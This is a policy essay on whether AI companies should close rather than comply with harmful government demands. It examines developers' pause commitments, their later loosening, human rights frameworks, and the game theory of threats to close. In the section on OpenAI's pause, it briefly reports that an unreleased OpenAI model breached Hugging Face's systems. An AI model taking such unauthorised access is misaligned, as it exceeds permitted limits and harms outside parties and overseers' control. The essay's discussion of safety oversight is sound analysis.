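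Leike's move is only partly reassuring, because he went to another frontier developer that wanted his research. If Anthropic closed, the remaining developers might have fewer places for its safety researchers or less interest in their results. Universities and institutes would probably welcome the researchers but could not give them a frontier model's weights.

The engineers who make models more capable would also move to other companies, and competitors would probably hire them faster than the safety researchers. A closure might therefore spread Anthropic's safety expertise thinly while helping its rivals build stronger models.

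Another objection is that a safety-minded developer speeds up the race it hopes to make safer. A leading company gives competitors a target and shows investors what is possible. Anthropic once shared this worry. It held back an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and said in 2023 that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. By June 2026 it was describing Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

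Even safety research can speed up AI development. Training models on people's ratings of the models' answers began partly as a way to make AI follow human intentions, and it helped turn language models into popular commercial products. But OpenAI and Google would have strong reasons to compete with each other even if Anthropic had never existed. Anthropic's closure might slow the race a little but would be unlikely to end it.

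### When the value of staying has no limit

The argument for staying can also justify complying with a series of demands that together do more harm than staying is worth. Suppose a company's leaders value its future research and services at 60 units, and a government makes a demand that would cause 10 units of harm if met. Complying looks better than closing, both for this demand and for each similar one that follows. After seven demands the company has done 70 units of harm, more than its future was worth, even though closing never looked better to its leaders at any step.

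Leaders should judge each demand together with the later ones that compliance is likely to invite. If they expect seven demands in all, closing at the first is better than complying with all of them, though refusing and staying in business may be better still. They should also lower their estimate of 60 as they make concessions, because each one may lose them staff, public trust or the freedom to publish.

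Leaders who have spent years building a company will find it hard to make that estimate honestly. They can make it easier to check by writing down, before the next demand arrives, what they expect their research to achieve. In 2023, OpenAI gave its critics something to check when it promised the Superalignment team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune reported the following year that the team never received it. When Leike left, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

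To judge what safety research would lose if a company closed, its leaders need to know whether the company's research has changed decisions, for example by delaying a profitable release or leading a competitor to adopt a safeguard. The number of papers it publishes is much less informative. Leaders should also ask how soon outsiders could have made the same discoveries. If institutes using other companies' models would have published most of them within a few months, keeping the company open would add little to the research.

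Warning signs would include managers blocking unwelcome findings, outside testers losing access, and senior safety researchers leaving because nobody acts on their work. A single resignation may reflect a personal quarrel, but several in a year with similar explanations would be hard to dismiss. Outside reviewers could judge this evidence better than executives, provided the company let them speak to staff privately and publish their findings.

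## What rules have companies set for stopping, and are they credible?

OpenAI's pledge of computing power to its Superalignment team was one of several promises developers have made to put safety ahead of speed. Some others set conditions for halting work, nearly all of which concern models that become too dangerous. The companies have since loosened the strictest conditions.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

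In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI feared that the last stage of a race to AGI would leave no time for safety precautions, and its withdrawal would give the leader more time to take them.

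The clause lets OpenAI judge for itself whether a competitor is close enough and careful enough, and OpenAI has never publicly invoked it. A company that wants to keep competing can easily decide that its closest rival does not share its values.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) does not repeat the Charter's promise to step aside. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to solve serious safety problems with governments and other developers "before proceeding further", but he does not say what would trigger one. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, although the Charter remained on the company's website with the clause intact. Earlier that month, Altman had written that nobody should hold AGI's "ring of power" and that the remedy was to share the technology widely. Someone who believes that has less reason to hand the lead to a single careful project.

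OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, published in April 2025, requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, the company must also reduce the risks during development. But *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI might adjust these requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the danger.

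In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work. One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and early tests suggested that another, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

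This is good evidence that a leading developer will accept some delay for safety without a government order. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would accept a long delay, since the company launched a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also began rewriting its framework just as its models approached the highest threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The rewrite may produce stricter rules, but it shows that the company can change its rules when they start to constrain it.

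### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the clearest promise to stop. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. It committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. In a footnote, it said that dangerous models from other companies would not justify relaxing its standards. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

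The company replaced that promise on 24 February 2026, the same day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. The timing was probably a coincidence, because Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for the change for about a year.

In the current version of its policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. A highly capable model is, roughly, one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that dramatically speeds up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is managing the risks well, it must delay until its own precautions are at least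 as good.

Anthropic has no duty to delay if a careless competitor is close behind. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and that it remains free to do so.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the company had weak evidence for persuading governments and competitors to act. Federal officials had become more interested in competitiveness than safety. Some of the planned safeguards were also more than any one company could achieve alone. For example, the research institute RAND had concluded that protecting model weights from the most capable states was not currently possible. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

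Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, goes further and argues that the old promise was a mistake. He writes that Anthropic had always been able to revise it, but accepts that the company gave the impression of a firm commitment. He also thinks the promise put pressure on the people assessing risk. If they declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, Anthropic might have had to halt development for years, so they had a strong incentive to find that it hadn't. Karnofsky felt this pressure himself, though he does not think they made unreasonable decisions.

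Many people outside Anthropic saw the revision as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that some now consider developers' safety commitments worthless, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot keep.

Anthropic had reserved the right to change the policy, and it announced the change openly. But the critics are right that the promise was weak. A pause matters most when competitors are moving ahead, and that is when Anthropic decided it could not keep its promise. It has since published four more versions of the policy, the latest in July. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto.

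Karnofsky's point about pressure applies to government demands too. If a company had promised to close rather than assist mass surveillance, its lawyers and executives would have a strong incentive to decide that a government programme did not count as mass surveillance.

### Google DeepMind's "on hold" clause

Google DeepMind's promise was weaker from the start. In May 2024, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* said that if a model neared a dangerous level before safeguards were ready, the company would "put on hold" further deployment or development, or else add other precautions. In February 2025, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* said that the company's response "may involve" a hold. Both versions are recorded in AGORA, a database of AI policies.

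Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) has no such clause. The company releases a model only after an internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable, and that body can consider what competitors sell. Google DeepMind reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if similar models are already available with few safeguards. It also argues that some precautions protect society only if every relevant developer adopts them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in the newsletter Frontier Risk, welcomes the stronger security standards but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

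| Developer | Earlier promise | Main rule in 2026 | Effect of careless competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stop competing with a careful project close to AGI | Reduce risks before release at High, and during development at Critical; under revision since August | OpenAI may loosen its requirements |
| Anthropic | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Delay if well ahead, or if all close competitors are careful | No duty to delay |
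| Google DeepMind | Put work on hold or add precautions | Release only if an internal body accepts the risk | The added risk may count as acceptable |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have moved towards the replaceability argument. The argument is reasonably convincing for dangerous models, because any developer could cause a catastrophe. It is less convincing as an excuse for helping to persecute someone.

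### Rules for harmful government demands

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The policies set conditions for halting work on a model based on its capabilities. An "any lawful use" clause could apply to a model that passes every safety test, in which case it would not trigger these conditions.

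Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains no rule for responding to a harmful government demand. The officer responsible for the policy reviews major contracts, but only for consistency with it, and it covers only catastrophic risks. Google DeepMind's framework is similarly limited to severe risks from models.

The closest equivalents to stopping rules are limits on particular uses. Anthropic's two exceptions and OpenAI's three "red lines" are uses that each company intends to refuse a government. OpenAI has also said it could end its Pentagon contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. But neither company's limits specify whether it would obey under protest, withdraw the model or close if a government used legal force to override them.

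General human rights standards give more guidance. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are not legally binding, but the OECD guidelines that Telenor's critics invoked over Myanmar take the same approach. Under both, a company that causes or contributes to an abuse should stop doing so. If it is only linked to the abuse through a customer, it should first use its leverage, or ability to change what the customer does. If it has too little, it should seek more, perhaps by working with other companies. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account any harm leaving might do to people's rights.

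A company that stays should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm, and it should accept the legal, financial and reputational consequences of staying. The more serious the abuse, the less time it should wait for improvement before leaving. Telenor's sale of its network shows why a company should also consider the harm that leaving would cause.

The Pentagon dispute partly followed this sequence. Anthropic tried to use its contract as leverage and, when that failed, offered to help with a handover. But the principles fit a supplier and its customer better than a company and its own government, because Anthropic can stop selling to the Pentagon and still be subject to American law. Under the principles, when national law conflicts with human rights, a company should look for ways to respect those rights as far as it can, but they do not specify when it should break the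 law or close.

The Global Network Initiative (GNI), founded in 2008, brings together technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, with human rights groups, academics and investors. Under its principles on free expression and privacy, a company should ask officials to put a demand in writing and explain its legal basis, interpret the demand narrowly, and seek changes if it is too broad. The company can then go to court or ask other authorities and human rights groups for help. GNI does not expect companies to challenge every demand. Independent assessors periodically examine whether members are making a good-faith effort to follow the principles, which is more outside scrutiny than most AI developers accept for their safety policies.

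GNI has begun applying this work to AI. Abdalla describes "reverse searches", in which police start with a prompt and ask the company who typed it. In one US child safety case, investigators identified a ChatGPT user from prompts he had shared with an undercover officer. Abdalla considers that request appropriately narrow. A government could use the same method to find everyone who had asked about a protest. AI agents increase the danger because some can read a user's email, browsing history and login details. GNI plans a report on how governments obtain such data.

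This guidance would help a developer respond to a demand for user data and, to some extent, a demand to assist surveillance. It would help less with demands involving autonomous weapons, because GNI's principles cover expression and privacy. Membership alone guarantees little. Telenor belonged to GNI while its Myanmar subsidiary was handing over customer records.

### Why a threat to close is hard to believe

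A company might hope to prevent a demand by announcing that it would close rather than comply. Whether this works depends on what officials think the company would do if they made the demand anyway.

Suppose the government first decides whether to make a demand. If it does, the company either complies or closes. The numbers below show how good or bad each outcome is for each side. The company's numbers include both lost money and the harm its leaders believe compliance would do to other people.

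| Result | Government | Company |
|---|---|---|
| The government holds back | 0 | 0 |
| The government demands and the company complies | 5 | −4 |
| The government demands and the company closes | −3 | −10 |

The company wants officials to believe it will close, because then they would not make the demand. But once they have made it, the company loses 10 by closing and 4 by complying. Officials can work this out in advance, so they make the demand and the company complies. Game theorists call such a threat non-credible because the company would not want to carry it out.

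The threat would be credible if the leaders thought complying was worse than −10, for example because they expected it to lead to mass killing. But officials cannot see what the leaders really think, and leaders who would comply have good reason to sound as determined as those who would refuse.

A threat to refuse is easier to believe than a threat to close. If turning down the Pentagon's clause meant a loss of 3 for Anthropic, the company would rather refuse than comply, so it would need no special commitment to follow through. This may help explain why Amodei's refusal was believable in February when a threat to close Anthropic would not have been. Officials can respond by making refusal more expensive, as Hegseth tried to do with his boycott.

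A company that refuses can also build a reputation for refusing, which may discourage later demands. Closing would not benefit the company in this way, because it would receive no more demands. Closing might help other developers by making officials more cautious, but the company would have to care a great deal about those developers to close for that reason.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how someone can gain by giving up options. Suppose the company arranges matters in advance so that complying would cost it an extra *c*. It will then close if

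4 + *c* > 10,

so *c* must be greater than 6. Officials who understand this now expect a demand to bring them −3, and they hold back. The company gets 0 instead of −4 and never has to close.

Officials don't need to be certain. If they think the company will close with probability *p*, they expect a demand to bring them

5(1 − *p*) − 3*p*,

which is negative when *p* is above 62.5 per cent. A company that officials consider 70 per cent likely to close would deter them in this example. One that they consider 50 per cent likely to close would not.

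All this assumes that officials would dislike the closure. If a competitor could take over so easily that closure was worth 1 to the government instead of −3, no commitment to close would deter officials, because the government would gain from making the demand whatever the company did. The Pentagon had agreements with eight other companies by May 2026, so even a sincere threat by one developer to close would have had little effect.

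### How a commitment can backfire

The company might be bluffing when it says it would shut down. If officials test it with a small demand and it complies, they will take its next warning less seriously, even if that warning is sincere. A government that expects bluffs has good reason to start with a demand too minor for the company to shut down over, and then ask for more.

Officials might also disbelieve a real commitment, or one department might make a demand without knowing how the company will respond. If officials make the demand anyway with probability *m*, a company that has bound itself expects to lose 10*m*. Without the commitment, it would comply and lose 4. The commitment is therefore worth having only if *m* is below 40 per cent, and this threshold is lower for a company whose closure would do much more damage.

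A commitment could even provoke a seizure. Suppose the government can also seize the company before making any demand. Seizure is worth 2 to the government, which gets the model but loses many of the staff, and the company loses 12. Without a commitment, officials prefer the ordinary demand, which is worth 5 to them, and the company loses only 4. If the company makes its threat to close credible, the demand is worth −3 to officials, so they do better by seizing the company.

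American law would make such a seizure difficult, as Truman found when he seized the steel mills, so officials may gain less from one than in this example. But they could take smaller steps for the same reason, such as demanding their own copy of the weights. They could also rely on the D.C. Circuit's ruling to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

Keeping a plan to close secret would avoid some of these dangers, but a secret plan cannot deter anyone, which is its purpose. It might still help the company carry out a decision it had already made.

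### Ways to commit in advance

Published limits are the easiest commitment to make and to abandon. Google kept its public pledge against AI weapons for almost seven years and then dropped it. A company that reverses such a pledge faces mainly embarrassment and perhaps some resignations. A specific limit is harder to evade quietly than a general one, so "we will not analyse purchased location records on Americans in bulk" is better than "we will not support mass surveillance". The risk of stopping wrongly is low, because the company can correct a limit that is too broad.

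The law can make a published policy somewhat more binding. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is meant to satisfy California's AI safety law and the European Union's code of practice. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and to justify material changes publicly, with fines for violations. But a company can still change its framework, and the requirement concerns catastrophic risk, so it would cover a promise to refuse surveillance work only if legislators extended it.

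Contract terms are harder to reverse because the other side has to agree. A developer could keep the right to end a government contract if officials use the model for a prohibited purpose. It could also forbid its cloud host to run the model for that purpose. These terms would restrain voluntary compliance, but they would do less against a valid order under the Defense Production Act, which protects companies that comply from damages. In the game above, the company might think it had made *c* large, then find that the law had reduced it to almost zero.

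A company could also require independent trustees to approve any decision to comply with certain listed kinds of demands. Anthropic already needs the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval for one kind of risk report. Extending that requirement to government demands would make it harder for an executive under pressure to give in quickly. Trustees can consider the facts, so they are less likely than a fixed rule to stop the company by mistake. But they can also be wrong, slow or open to pressure, and they cannot release the company from a lawful order.

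An exit plan instead makes closure less costly. A developer could fund the transition, decide who would look after the weights, and rehearse turning off its services. If this reduced the cost of closing from 10 to 6, *c* would need to be only a little above 2 for the threat to be credible. A plan is also useful if the company has to close for another reason, and it doesn't force anyone to act. But officials may see it as preparation for defiance, so it should explain how essential services would continue.

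The firmest commitment would be an automatic one, such as a system that deleted the weights when officials made a particular demand. It would also be the most dangerous, because someone would have to define the demand in advance, and a forged letter or a software error could trigger it. A system with a 2 per cent chance of being triggered by mistake each year would have about an 18 per cent chance of it happening within ten years.

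The June order shows how a badly written trigger could fail. A company that had promised to close if the government took control of access to its models might have shut down on 12 June over an order that officials withdrew within three weeks.

| Commitment | How hard it is to reverse | Risk of stopping wrongly | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published limits | Easy, with some embarrassment | Low | The company can rewrite them under pressure |
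| Contract terms | Harder, because the other party must agree | Low to moderate | A valid legal order may override them |
| Trustee approval | Hard if the charter requires it | Moderate | Trustees may give in or misjudge |
| Exit plan | Easy to abandon, though the preparations remain useful | Low | It does not require the company to stop |
| Automatic deletion | Impossible once it has happened | High | It cannot recognise a mistake |

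A company could combine the first four by publishing the specific uses it will refuse, writing them into its contracts, requiring trustees to approve any exception, and keeping an exit plan funded. This would make its refusal more credible without obliging it to close. Officials would still doubt a threat to close, and they would be right to unless the company's leaders considered complying worse than closing.

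Such a company should also publish how it will decide. It could promise to seek a court ruling first if there is time, to give its trustees the government's evidence as well as its own, and to explain the decision publicly as far as the law allows. Outsiders could then check whether it had followed this procedure, even if they could not tell whether its judgement was right.
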